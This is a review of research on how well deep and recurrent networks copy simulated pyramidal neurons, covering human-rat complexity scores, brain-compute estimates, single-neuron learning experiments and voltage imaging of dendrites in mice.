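The simulated cell was a compartmental model that Etay Hay and colleagues published in 2011. It has 12 kinds of ion channel and can produce calcium spikes in its upper apical dendrite. Beniaguev and colleagues covered its dendrites with excitatory synapses that had NMDA receptors and with inhibitory synapses. Every synapse received random spikes at rates that changed over time. The total input was about equal to that from 8,000 excitatory synapses at one spike per second each and 2,000 inhibitory synapses at four, and the cell fired about once a second.

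The team divided time into steps of 1 millisecond. At each step, the network received the recent input spikes and predicted the voltage at the soma and the probability that the cell would fire. The successful network was a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights to a window of recent input as the window slides forward in time. This kind of network stores nothing between steps, so the window has to include all the past input needed for the prediction.

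The team first tried the method on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 inputs. One hidden unit was enough to copy it. After training, the unit's weights decayed exponentially for earlier spikes, matching the decay of the neuron's voltage.

The layer 5 cell was much harder to copy. Fully connected networks, both deep and wide, failed, but a convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units succeeded, explaining 94.6% of the variance in the soma's voltage. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

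The team measured how well the network predicted spikes by the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that the network gives a higher firing probability to a random millisecond in which the cell fired than to a random one in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The seven-layer network reached 0.9911.

That is less impressive than it looks, because the cell fires only about once per second and is silent for the other 999 milliseconds. With an AUC of 0.9911, about 9 of those silent milliseconds score higher, on average, than the one with the spike. To turn probabilities into predicted spikes, the team chose a threshold that gave a false alarm in 0.2% of silent milliseconds, or about two per second. Many of these false alarms may fall right beside a true spike, though. As Beniaguev and colleagues point out, a perfect copy running 1 millisecond late would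 get every spike wrong by this measure.

### Without NMDA receptors

Most of the extra depth was needed to copy the effects of the NMDA receptors. When the team removed these receptors' current, a fully connected network with a single hidden layer of 128 units copied the cell equally well, with an AUC of 0.9913. The cell still had its other dendritic channels, and one hidden unit was still too few to copy it.

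The smaller network gave almost no weight to inputs on the apical tuft. Without NMDA receptors, those inputs hardly affected the cell's firing, although calcium spikes still occurred occasionally. Removing the receptors therefore made the branches add their inputs more simply and also left a large part of the dendritic tree with little effect on firing. The team had to give the cell more input to keep it firing at the same rate, so the two versions of the cell also received different input spikes.

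A single branch with NMDA receptors was easy to copy. The team took the layer 2/3 cell that Branco, Clark and Häusser had simulated in 2010 and activated nine synapses on one branch at random. Four hidden units were enough, and one of them responded most to sequences that ran towards the soma. When the team activated the nine synapses one after another in various orders, the network's predictions of the peak voltage correlated at 0.99 with the true values. The difficulty of copying the whole cell therefore seems to come from many branches acting together.

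Beniaguev and colleagues assume that learning changes only the cell's synapses, which correspond to the copy's input. The later layers stand for the cell's shape and channels, which are fixed, so even a cell that needs a seven-layer copy can't learn like a seven-layer network. They suggest using the copy to train the cell on a real task, which would test more directly what the cell can compute.

### A complexity score for human and rat cells

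The same laboratory later turned the method around. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, fixed the size of the network and measured how badly it copied different cells. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in July 2026 under another title. Their functional complexity index, or FCI, is:

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

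The denominator equals 2. An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, 0.99 gives 0.5, and 0.9 gives 1, so a higher index means a worse copy.

The team built computer models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells from reconstructions of real cells' shapes, with three per species from each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. All 24 had the same passive membrane properties, but each cell's synapses were based on measurements from its own species. The team adjusted the random input so that every cell fired about once per second, since firing rates alone could affect the score. For each cell, it simulated 12,000 stretches of 10 seconds and trained a three-layer convolutional network, with 128 units per layer, from three random starting points. Training took a total of about 2.3 years of graphics processor time, split across many processors.

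The index averaged 0.380 for human cells and 0.224 for rat cells. The team's data release, *FCI neuron TCNs*, lists every score, and the lowest human score (0.315) is above the highest rat score (0.251). The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells, so the network copied cells from both species well but made about twice as many ranking errors on the human ones.

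Each published score is the best of three training runs, and the runs could differ a lot. For one rat layer 5 cell, the scores were 0.251, 0.270 and 0.315, so its worst copy was as poor as the best copy of the easiest human cell. This variation matters little for the difference between the species, but more for the comparisons between layers, which rest on three cells each. Layer 2/3 cells scored highest in humans and layer 5 cells in rats.

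### Size and synapses

Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses to find out how much of the gap came from the cells' shape. The human cells still scored higher, but by much less.

They then compared the scores with 58 measurements of the cells' shapes. The total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor, explaining 74% of the variance. Adding the length of the longest branch between two branch points raised this to 81%, and the best four measurements explained 88%. Choosing the best four from 58 with only 24 cells probably makes the fit look better than it is. The team also notes that 23 measurements explain the scores completely, but a linear formula with 23 measurements and a constant can fit almost any 24 numbers exactly.

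The effect of surface area has at least two possible explanations. The team suggests that larger trees may let distant branches work more independently. But the simulated cells also had one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite, so larger cells gave the network more inputs to process, and the index may partly reflect the number of inputs.

The main differences between the human and rat synapses were that the human ones passed more current and their NMDA receptors responded more steeply to voltage. Giving cells one of these properties raised the scores slightly, while giving them both raised them much more. On one branch of a human cell, synapses with both properties began to amplify one another sharply once about 35 were active together. Rat synapses on the same branch added linearly up to about 50.

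It is less certain how well these settings describe human cells. Aizenbud and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Guilherme Testa-Silva and colleagues that found a high threshold for NMDA spikes in human layer 2/3 cells. The models also had voltage-gated channels only in the soma and axon, so they couldn't produce the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues recorded from human dendrites.

### Hard to copy, or hard to copy this way?

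Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, presents the result as evidence that human neurons have greater computational power. Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* adds that the result may inspire AI built from more powerful units. Both rely on the idea that a cell that is hard to copy must compute a lot.

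A simple device with memory shows why this may not follow. A switch that flips whenever a pulse arrives stores one bit, which records whether the number of pulses so far is odd or even. To copy the switch, a feedforward network that receives the last 1,000 time steps has to compute the parity of 1,000 inputs, which takes 1,000 hidden units in the one-layer design described earlier. The network also fails once earlier pulses drop out of its window. The size of the copy would therefore overstate the switch's computing power.

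Neurons have memory because their voltages and ion channels take time to settle. A convolutional network has to use weights in place of that memory. In the data that Beniaguev and colleagues released, the simulated layer 5 cell has 1,278 input channels. If each of 128 units in the network's first layer takes input from all of them over 50 milliseconds, that layer alone has about 8 million weights.

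Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, copied the same cell with a network that has memory. Their Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron stores about 20 numbers, each of which decays at its own rate. At every time step, each number m changes by this rule:

new m = κm + λ(1 − κ)Δm, with κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

Δt is the length of the step, τ is the number's time constant, and λ controls the size of the update. Without updates, each number decays like the voltage of an integrate-and-fire neuron. A small network with one hidden layer calculates Δm from the current input and all the stored numbers, so the effect of an input can depend on earlier inputs. The output is a weighted sum of the stored numbers.

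Spieler and colleagues also made a version that first adds up neighbouring inputs in 45 overlapping groups, like inputs on the same branch, and gives only the 45 sums to the small network. They compared both with several other models:

| Copy of the same simulated cell | Trainable parameters | AUC for spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| ELM neuron with one stored number and a plain weighted sum | 1,286 | 0.926 |
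| ELM neuron with branches, smallest successful version | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| ELM neuron without branches | about 53,000 | above 0.991 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | about 266,000 | above 0.991 |
| Convolutional network | about 10 million | about 0.991 |

So the millions of weights, and probably the seven layers too, were needed mostly because the network had no memory. We can therefore infer little about how much a cell computes from the fact that copying it takes a deep convolutional network.

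The cell still wasn't a point neuron with one leaky voltage. The integrate-and-fire neuron had an AUC of 0.912, which means that about 88 of every 999 silent milliseconds ranked above the average spike, compared with about 9 for the better copies. It may not have had its best weights, because its voltage seems to have stayed below the firing threshold after training. But the ELM neuron with a plain weighted sum did only slightly better. The full ELM neuron needed between 10 and 20 stored numbers, and it did much worse without its hidden layer.

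The successful version with branches resembles the two-layer model with memory added. Inputs add up within a branch, and the interesting interactions happen afterwards. The grouping also had to match the cell's shape, since accuracy fell when neighbouring inputs weren't grouped together. This is good evidence that an input's position matters in the simulated cell. The copy has fewer parameters than a pyramidal cell has synapses.

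The complexity index may also depend on the type of network used to compute it. Aizenbud and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of cells with two-layer and seven-layer networks, and Shapira and colleagues show a human cell scoring above a rat cell at every depth they plot, but all of these networks were convolutional. If human cells are harder to copy mainly because their internal states last longer or are more numerous, the two species might score more alike with a recurrent network. An ELM neuron would be a natural choice for this test.

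Some copying errors may have nothing to do with computation. When a cell is near its threshold, a tiny difference in voltage determines whether it fires in a given millisecond, so even a very good copy will miss some spikes. Spieler and colleagues suspect that this kind of uncertainty limited the accuracy of their best models. A cell that spends more time near threshold could therefore get a high index without doing anything more useful.

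### What the ELM neuron can do by itself

Spieler and colleagues also trained ELM neurons on ordinary machine-learning tasks. In one, the neuron received spikes representing two spoken digits, one after the other, and had to give their sum. The ELM neuron did better than an LSTM with about five times as many parameters, particularly when the recordings had short time steps. A network of integrate-and-fire neurons did poorly.

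In a harder task, models received an image one pixel at a time, about 16,000 pixels in all, and had to determine whether a path connected two dots. A single ELM neuron was right 77% of the time. A standard Transformer did not learn the task, while Mega, a larger network designed for long sequences, reached 98%.

Spieler and colleagues gave these ELM neurons 100 or 150 stored numbers, far more than the copy of the cortical cell needed, and trained them with backpropagation through time. They warn against drawing conclusions about what a single cortical neuron can learn. But the results suggest that many slow memories combined with nonlinear mixing of inputs make a useful artificial unit, whether or not a real neuron works that way.

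### How faithful does a copy need to be?

Every copy described so far is trained to match a simulation, so even a perfect copy would reproduce the simulation's errors. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) compares trained copies of simulated human neurons with the simulations, and the simulations with recordings from real cells. On every measure except missed firing, the copies were closer to the simulations than the simulations were to the real cells. Improving the simulations, or training directly on enough recordings, may therefore matter as much as improving the copies.

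The input was also artificial. A brain may use only a small range of the patterns that random input produces, in which case a much simpler copy would be good enough. But random input seldom activates many neighbouring synapses at once, so a cell whose related inputs are close together might use its branches' nonlinearities more often than these simulations suggest.

It is also unclear whether a copy has to reproduce each spike to the millisecond. Spieler and colleagues note that neurons do not face the task of matching another neuron's output. If a target cell averages over hundreds of inputs, a missing spike will hardly change its response. In the auditory system, exact timing probably matters much more. How precise a copy must be depends on what the rest of the brain does with the cell's output, which none of these studies measured.

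### From one neuron to a whole brain

The amount of computation needed to copy a neuron also affects estimates of how much computing power it would take to match a brain. People usually express these estimates in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications, that a computer performs per second.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) was written for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to help forecast when AI might match human abilities. After consulting more than 30 experts and considering four methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain. A high-end AI chip from 2022 can do about that many low-precision operations per second.

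A rough calculation gives the same figure. Suppose a brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each, every synapse receives one spike per second, and each spike costs one operation:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 1 × 1 = 10¹⁵ operations per second

This assumes a point neuron. Every incoming spike costs one addition, and the dendrites cost nothing.

The copies of the layer 5 cell make it possible to include dendrites in the same calculation. If a copy uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, it needs about 2,000 operations per parameter per second.

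| Model of each neuron | Operations per neuron per second | For 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One addition per incoming spike | 10⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| ELM neuron with branches, 8,000-parameter version | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| ELM neuron without branches, 53,000 parameters | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Convolutional network, 10 million parameters | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

This method would have given an estimate of about two million of those AI chips in 2021 and, with the ELM neuron, about 1,600 two years later. The drop reflects a change in the model, not in the brain. Beniaguev and colleagues had described the size of their network as an upper bound, since a smaller one might do the same job.

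The multiplication also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. About four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells. In simulations, a single linear sum reproduced the voltage of granule cells well. For the roughly 16 billion neurons of the cortex alone, the ELM neuron with branches gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁷. That figure could be too low, because human cells may need more computation than rat cells and the copies leave out slower processes such as changes in synaptic strength.

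Later estimates handle dendrites in different ways. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ but notes that exact signal timing and the chemical environment can matter. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ as a reference value from a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and notes that counting what dendrites do before a spike raises the figure by orders of magnitude. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a 2008 range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ for simulating a human brain, depending on the level of detail. It calculates separate requirements for integrate-and-fire neurons and for five-compartment cells, which could capture some dendritic computation.

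These numbers apply to two different questions. Emulating a particular brain requires reproducing whatever its neurons do, so a copy of a pyramidal cell that needs less computation directly reduces the total. Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks, which a machine could do without imitating any neuron. For that question, the computation needed to copy a dendrite matters only to the extent that what the dendrite computes helps with the task and no method requiring less computation would do.

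## Training one simulated neuron on images, speech and parity

To test what a neuron could learn to do, researchers choose a task, adjust a simulated cell's synapses, and count how often the cell gives the right answer. A network that only copies the cell's response to random input can't show this. The results depend heavily on the training method. A detailed model of a cortical cell did no better than a perceptron when trained with Rosenblatt's rule, but the same type of cell learned tasks that no perceptron can perform when trained with backpropagation.

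### The perceptron rule in a detailed cell

Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, used the rat layer 5 cell model that Beniaguev and colleagues copied. They gave it 1,000 excitatory synapses with NMDA receptors and made random patterns that each activated 200 synapses at once. The cell had to fire at least once for half of the patterns and stay silent for the rest. They trained the synaptic strengths with the perceptron rule, keeping every strength at or above zero.

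The team placed the synapses on different parts of the cell and compared the results with those of a perceptron that also had only excitatory weights. All versions learned 100 patterns perfectly, but larger sets revealed differences:

| Position of the synapses | Accuracy on 1,000 patterns | Accuracy on 2,000 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None (perceptron) | 100% | 77% |
| Soma | 100% | 76% |
| Basal dendrites | 100% | 75% |
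| Apical tuft | 62% | 56% |

With synapses spread over the whole cell, the simulated neuron classified 70.5% of 2,000 patterns correctly. A perceptron with only excitatory weights can store about one random pattern per synapse, so perfect accuracy on 2,000 patterns was not possible.

The tuft's inputs could fire the cell, or it would have failed on 100 patterns too. The problem was that each tuft synapse has a maximum effect on the soma, because even a very strong synapse can't raise the local voltage above about 0 mV, and only a small part of that rise reaches the soma. With 200 synapses active, the tuft is close to this limit, so strengthening one of them adds little. The perceptron rule kept strengthening tuft synapses far beyond the biological range, but accuracy stayed low. When Moldwin and Segev replaced the tuft synapses with ones that inject a fixed current whatever the voltage, accuracy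 rose to 98.5% on 1,000 patterns and 74.5% on 2,000.

The tuft did almost as well as the soma on an easier task, telling apart noisy versions of two patterns. With 100 of the 1,000 inputs flipped, the tuft scored 82% and the perceptron 85%.

The cell's NMDA receptors and calcium channels gave it no advantage over the perceptron in these tests. The synapses were placed at random, and the perceptron rule changes each synapse the same way regardless of which neighbours are active, so the training did not favour combinations of inputs that a branch could amplify. By contrast, the learning rule for Lauditi and colleagues' branched cell took each branch's response into account.

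### A tree of two-input units

Jones and Kording (2020), in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, replaced the detailed cell with an abstract tree that backpropagation can train directly. Each unit in the tree takes a weighted sum of two inputs and applies a leaky ReLU, which has a slight slope for negative values where an ordinary ReLU is flat. The 1,024 pixels of an image enter at the tips, and pairs of signals merge at each level until one remains. Each pixel enters only once, so the whole tree has just 2,047 adjustable numbers.

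A real axon often forms several synapses on the same cell. To imitate this, the team used up to 32 copies of the tree, gave each copy the same image, and combined their results in one output unit. They tested the trees on seven image collections, choosing from each the two classes that a linear classifier found hardest to separate. They also trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer and almost exactly as many adjustable numbers as the trees. The table gives accuracy on four of the seven tasks.

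| Task | Linear classifier | One tree | Network matched to one tree | 32 trees | Network matched to 32 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3 or 5 | 87.5% | 92.2% | 95.5% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| T-shirt or shirt | 67.5% | 79.0% | 82.6% | 83.0% | 82.9% |
| Two letters | 58.2% | 85.2% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cat or dog | 52.5% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 57.8% | 56.5% |

A single tree beat the linear classifier on six of the seven tasks, but the matched network, with only two hidden units, beat the single tree on five. The tree's advantage over the linear classifier therefore came from its nonlinear units, and arranging them as a tree usually made performance worse.

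Repeating the inputs removed much of that handicap. Each repeat lets a pixel combine with others in a new way in a tree, whereas repetition adds nothing in a point neuron, where two synapses from the same axon act as one weight. However, 32 trees also have 32 times as many parameters as one, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra parameters from that of the new combinations.

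The linear classifier may also have been a weak baseline. Each run used about a tenth of the training images, which leaves roughly 1,000 images for the two digits, about as many as each image has pixels. Linear discriminant analysis, the method used, can do badly when those two numbers are close, and a better-trained weighted sum might have narrowed the gap.

The tree is only loosely biological. Its weights can be negative anywhere, even between branches. Accuracy generally fell when the team put the pixels in random order, so the tree benefited from having neighbouring pixels on the same branch. The 32 repeats also far exceed the roughly four synapses per pair of cells that Jones and Kording cite from electron microscopy.

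### Backpropagation through a copy of the cell

Training a detailed cell this way is harder because the usual simulators calculate voltages but not the gradients that backpropagation needs. Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), proposed getting the gradients from the deep network that copies the cell. Backpropagation can calculate how a small change in any input would change the copy's output, and the detailed simulation should respond in nearly the same way. The thesis includes a first attempt to make one cell compute XOR by choosing where its synapses go.

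A preprint from June 2026, *What can a neuron compute* (2026), develops this idea into a method called TwinProp, after the "digital twin" that stands in for the cell. It has three steps:

1. Train a deep network to copy a detailed model of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell, millisecond by millisecond.
2. Feed the task's inputs into the copy and use backpropagation to adjust the strengths and locations of the synapses, leaving the copy itself unchanged.
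3. Put those synapses on the detailed cell model and measure its accuracy.

Backpropagation works by small changes, but a synapse can't move gradually from the tuft to a basal branch. A simple solution is to let each input contact the neuron in many places and train the strength of every contact, treating any contact whose strength falls to zero as having no synapse.

The last step guards against errors in the copy. A copy trained on random input may be inaccurate for the unusual patterns that training produces, so backpropagation could settle on synapses that work only in the copy. If the detailed cell also gives the right answers, the solution doesn't depend on such errors, though it still depends on how well the detailed model represents a real cell.

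### What the trained cell could do

The authors' online thread about the preprint gives these accuracies for the image and sound tasks:

| Task | Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron | Simulated layer 5 cell | Seven-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats against dogs | 55% | about 80% | 83% |
| Spoken words | 55% | 71% | 73% |

On both tasks, the cell closed almost nine tenths of the gap between the integrate-and-fire neuron and the deep network, and it did much better than a perceptron. But 83% is not a high score for a deep network, since large image networks have distinguished cats from dogs far more accurately for over a decade. The cell came close to one particular network on one version of the task.

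The thread also reports 99.4% accuracy on parity with 4 bits and 91.2% with 10. A single linear threshold unit can't compute parity, but it can get some answers right. With 10 bits, it does best by firing when at least five are on, which gives the right answer for 638 of the 1,024 patterns, or 62%. With 4 bits, its best possible score is 11 out of 16, or 69%. The simulated cell scored well above both limits, so it can't have been acting as a single weighted sum and threshold.

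The cell also learned XOR, dividing the task between its apical tuft and its basal dendrites. Such a division can work if each bit has two groups of axons, one that fires when the bit is on and one that fires when it is off. The cell must then fire for "X on and Y off" or for "X off and Y on". If the first pair of groups connects to the tuft and the second to a basal branch, each region has to amplify only its own pair. When both bits are on, each region receives one active group instead of two and doesn't amplify it. This is the same as the earlier task with inputs A, B, C and D on two branches. It needs only ordinary amplification, whereas the XOR that Li and colleagues found in simulated human cells relied on depolarisation block.

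*What can a neuron compute* reports that removing the NMDA receptors' nonlinearity or the voltage-dependent channels, or collapsing the dendritic tree, markedly reduced accuracy. On harder tasks, the cell also used nonlinear responses across more of the tree. This is good evidence that the trained cell relied on its dendrites. However, damaging a finely tuned system usually makes it worse, so the fairest comparison is with a simpler cell trained from the start. The integrate-and-fire neuron is one such cell, though it lacks all the removed features at once.

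### Storing parity or learning the rule

A score of 91.2% on 10-bit parity could mean that the cell learned the rule or that it memorised most of the answers. An experimenter can tell which by training the cell on, say, 900 of the 1,024 patterns and testing it on the other 124. A cell that had only memorised answers could not reliably get the new ones right. 4-bit parity has only 16 patterns, too few for a convincing test. Missing one of them would lower the score to 93.75%, so the reported 99.4% must be an average over repeated presentations or several trained cells.

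The cell's success on random Boolean tasks suggests that it may have memorised the answers to parity too. In the random tasks, each pattern of on and off inputs has an arbitrary answer, so a learner has to memorise the answers and can't work out the answer to a pattern it hasn't seen. Unless the cell also did well on unseen parity patterns, the parity result is best treated as a measure of how much it can store.

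This result is less impressive the more adjustable synapses the neuron has. If each of 10 bits could contact all 1,278 input channels of the cell that Beniaguev and colleagues copied, training could adjust 12,780 synaptic strengths, more than 12 for each pattern. The parity network described earlier makes no mistakes with only 10 hidden units and 121 adjustable numbers, including biases.

A point neuron could not have used the extra synapses, though, because all the synapses from one bit would add up to a single weight. It would have only 11 adjustable numbers, including the bias, no matter how many synapses it had. Repeating an input in many places can help only a cell that treats inputs differently depending on where they arrive. In this respect, the results from the detailed cell confirm what Jones and Kording found with repeated trees.

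### How much work the input does

Images and speech recordings have to be converted into spikes before they reach the cell, and the conversion may do part of the task by picking out useful features. A rat's layer 5 cell doesn't receive raw pixels either, because the retina and several groups of neurons process the image first.

If a well-trained vision network had already identified features such as ears and snouts, a weighted sum of those features should have separated cats from dogs easily. The integrate-and-fire neuron scored 55%, which suggests that the input didn't make the task nearly that easy. This argument assumes that the integrate-and-fire neuron received the same input as the cell and was well trained, and training is harder for a unit whose output is a spike.

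The 80% score isn't directly comparable to the 56% to 58% that Jones and Kording got from raw pixels. Their ordinary networks also scored only about 56%, with fewer than 1,000 training images per run. More images, different pictures or better preprocessing could account for much of the gap, so the gap doesn't show that a detailed cell is better than an abstract tree.

### Many cells instead of one

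A single cell that rivals a small network would be most useful if networks of such cells outperformed networks of simple ones. He, Du and Huang (2026), in *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation*, compared the two for cells with passive dendrites. They gave every detailed cell the shape of a mouse layer 2/3 pyramidal cell. They also simulated a second set of simple neurons and used their voltages to obtain the slopes for backpropagation.

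With five hidden layers of 256 cells, the network classified 98.42% of handwritten digits correctly. An ordinary network of the same layout scored 98.45%, and a network of cells reduced to their somas scored 98.47%. All three scored about 53% on small colour photographs in ten classes. Dendrites helped with digit images that an attacker had altered to mislead a different network, but only when the alterations were strong.

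The equal scores on unaltered images are not surprising. For steady input, He and colleagues show that each cell's average voltage is a weighted sum of its inputs, with the losses along the dendrites included in the weights. We therefore learn little from the experiment about NMDA receptors or dendritic spikes, on which the TwinProp cell relied. Models this detailed are also slow to train. The digit network took a day on one high-end graphics processor, and the team estimated that a convolutional network for the colour photographs would take four weeks.

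### Could a living cell find the same synapses?

TwinProp shows that suitable synapses exist for a task, but a living cell would need another way to find them. The cell has no copy of itself through which to send errors backwards, and no obvious place to keep the intermediate results that, as Hu and colleagues point out, conventional backpropagation stores for its backward pass. It also can't try every location at once, as TwinProp can, because a synapse can form only where an axon passes close to a dendrite.

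Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, came closer to what a real cell might do. They used cable theory to work out how each synapse in a detailed pyramidal cell model affects the cell's firing, including through its interactions with other active synapses. They then found an approximation that needs only signals available at the synapse. With this approach, the model learned to fire for certain combinations of input patterns and stay silent for others, a task that requires nonlinear processing.

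So a cell doesn't need full backpropagation to make some use of its dendrites. But the task was much smaller than 10-bit parity, and the cell still needed a signal about when it should have fired. A more demanding test would start from the same randomly placed synapses and train one detailed cell with TwinProp and another with a local rule. Comparing their scores would show how much of the cell's potential a plausible learning rule can reach.

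## Recordings from dendrites in living mice

TwinProp sets a simulated cell's synapses so that its branches become useful. A real cell has whatever synapses it has grown, and other neurons determine when they are active. Researchers have to record from living animals to find out whether branches act as separate units under those conditions. They need to know both whether a branch's voltage differs from the voltage elsewhere in the cell and whether that difference changes the cell's firing or its synapses.

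### Watching voltage instead of calcium

Until recently, most researchers who studied dendrites in living animals used fluorescent calcium sensors. Voltage imaging instead uses a protein in the cell's membrane whose brightness changes with the membrane voltage. The camera must take hundreds of pictures a second, often 1,000, because a spike lasts only a millisecond or two.

Calcium is worth measuring in itself because it helps trigger changes in synapses, but it is a poor guide to voltage. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A dendrite-resolved, in vivo transfer function from spike patterns to dendritic Ca2+*, point out that calcium signals last about 100 times as long as the voltage events that cause them, and that weaker voltage changes may leave no calcium signal. According to the review *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation*, calcium imaging also misses the drops in voltage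 through which inhibition may block inputs.

Calcium can also make branches look more separate than they are. Calcium channels open steeply once the voltage passes a certain level, so a small difference in voltage can become a large difference in calcium. Suppose calcium enters at a rate proportional to m², where

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V − V₀)/3))

V is the rise in voltage and V₀ is the level at which m reaches one half. In an invented example where V₀ is 30 mV, a branch that reaches 33 mV has an m² of 0.53 and a branch that reaches 27 mV has an m² of 0.07, so a voltage difference of about a fifth produces a sevenfold difference in calcium inflow. Wu and colleagues fitted a formula of this form, with an added term for the driving force, to real dendrites, and it explained 88% of the variation in the size of the calcium signals.

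Researchers recorded voltage and calcium together in 12 pyramidal cells of CA2, a small hippocampal region involved in social memory, while mice walked along a virtual track. A single output spike raised the voltage even in the most distant dendrites, almost half a millimetre from the soma, but produced no detectable calcium signal there. In one cell, calcium rose in one branch but not another during one burst, and the reverse happened during the next. Each time, the voltage was only slightly higher in the branch where calcium rose. Calcium recordings alone might have suggested that the two branches were working independently.

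Voltage imaging needs bright light, which gradually destroys the dye, and a high frame rate, which limits how many cells a microscope can record at once. In Wu and colleagues' recordings, which typically lasted ten minutes, the voltage signal lost 29% of its brightness. Voltage studies therefore tend to cover few cells for short periods and can miss rare events.

### Shared voltage in the cortex

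In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) imaged layer 2/3 pyramidal cells in the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. Two cameras, focused at different depths, recorded the soma and several apical branches at the same time. The cells contained a light-sensitive channel, so the team could excite a chosen part of a cell with a spot of blue light.

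When the mice were anaesthetised or sitting quietly, the voltage in different branches mostly rose and fell together. The team measured this with the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two traces have the same shape and 0 when they are unrelated. Noise in the images lowers the coefficient even if the true voltages are identical, so the team also estimated a ceiling, the highest value the noise would allow. The table gives the results for branches more than 300 micrometres apart, measured along the dendrites. Its last column divides the measured value by the ceiling as a rough correction for noise.

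| State of the mouse | Measured correlation | Ceiling set by noise | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetised | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Awake | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

Squaring the corrected values gives the share of one branch's voltage variation that can be predicted from the voltage in a distant branch. This share is about 60% under anaesthesia and 35% in awake mice. Wong-Campos and colleagues describe the voltage as largely shared across the apical dendrites. That description fits the anaesthetised mice better than the awake ones, in which distant branches clearly had some activity of their own.

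Some brief spikes appeared in one branch without a spike at the soma or in the other recorded branches. They occurred 0.67 times a minute under anaesthesia and 3.25 times a minute in awake mice, where output spikes occurred about 77 times a minute. None of these isolated spikes triggered an output spike. When the team puffed air at the whiskers, all the fast dendritic spikes it detected had started at the soma and travelled back into the dendrites.

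The true rate for a whole cell is presumably higher, because the team recorded only three to five branches at a time. The recordings were only about a minute long and came from nine cells, so the finding that no isolated event triggered an output spike probably rests on a few dozen events. The finding is good evidence that isolated events do not usually make these cells fire, but the team could have missed occasional exceptions.

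Earlier recordings from the visual cortex suggested that dendrites there often generate their own fast spikes during vision. The researchers placed an electrode on a dendrite but did not record the soma's voltage at the same time, so they had to infer where each spike began. Wong-Campos and colleagues leave open whether the disagreement comes from the methods or from a real difference between visual and touch areas.

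### Shared input or one electrical unit?

Two branches can have similar voltages because current flows easily between them, or because they receive similar inputs. To tell these explanations apart, Wong-Campos and colleagues shone light on single branches. In the four cells they tested this way, the voltage rose mainly in the targeted branch. They concluded that the natural correlations mostly reflect shared input. This is plausible, since earlier recordings in lightly anaesthetised rats had found a correlation of about 0.75 between the voltages of pairs of neighbouring cells, which can't share current through a common dendrite.

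In the two-layer model, each branch acts as a hidden unit. Two hidden units in an artificial network also have similar outputs if they receive similar inputs, but they can respond differently when their inputs differ. The high correlations show that the branches of these cells were mostly doing the same thing while the mouse sat still, but the branches may still be able to do different things.

Cornejo and colleagues' recordings from basal dendrites of the same type of cell, in anaesthetised mice, fit this account. Isolated inputs barely reached the soma. But when the soma was already depolarised, presumably because many inputs were active, the average rise was 24 mV in the spine, 19 mV in the dendrite and 15 mV at the soma. So the voltage can be very uneven across the cell when one small part is active and fairly even when many parts are. A correlation calculated over a whole recording mostly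 reflects the large, widespread changes.

Wong-Campos and colleagues limit their conclusions to anaesthesia and quiet wakefulness, and say that results may differ for other behaviours or types of neuron. They cite calcium recordings in which activity in the apical dendrites of layer 2/3 cells became less coupled to activity in the soma during REM sleep.

### Two or three compartments in the hippocampus

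Researchers imaged voltage from the basal to the apical dendrites of CA1 neurons through a tiny implanted prism while mice moved around a virtual environment. Although these cells have dozens of branches, two or three compartments (basal dendrites, soma and apical dendrites) were enough to describe most of the voltage changes. Fast dendritic spikes almost always began as spikes travelling back from the soma, so they usually resulted from the cell's firing rather than causing it.

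The dendrites still influenced firing in these cells. Some of the returning spikes set off a slower plateau in the apical dendrites, and the plateau made the soma fire a complex spike, which is a burst on top of a lasting depolarisation. This makes the cells more like the two-compartment model of the layer 5 neuron described earlier than like the two-layer model.

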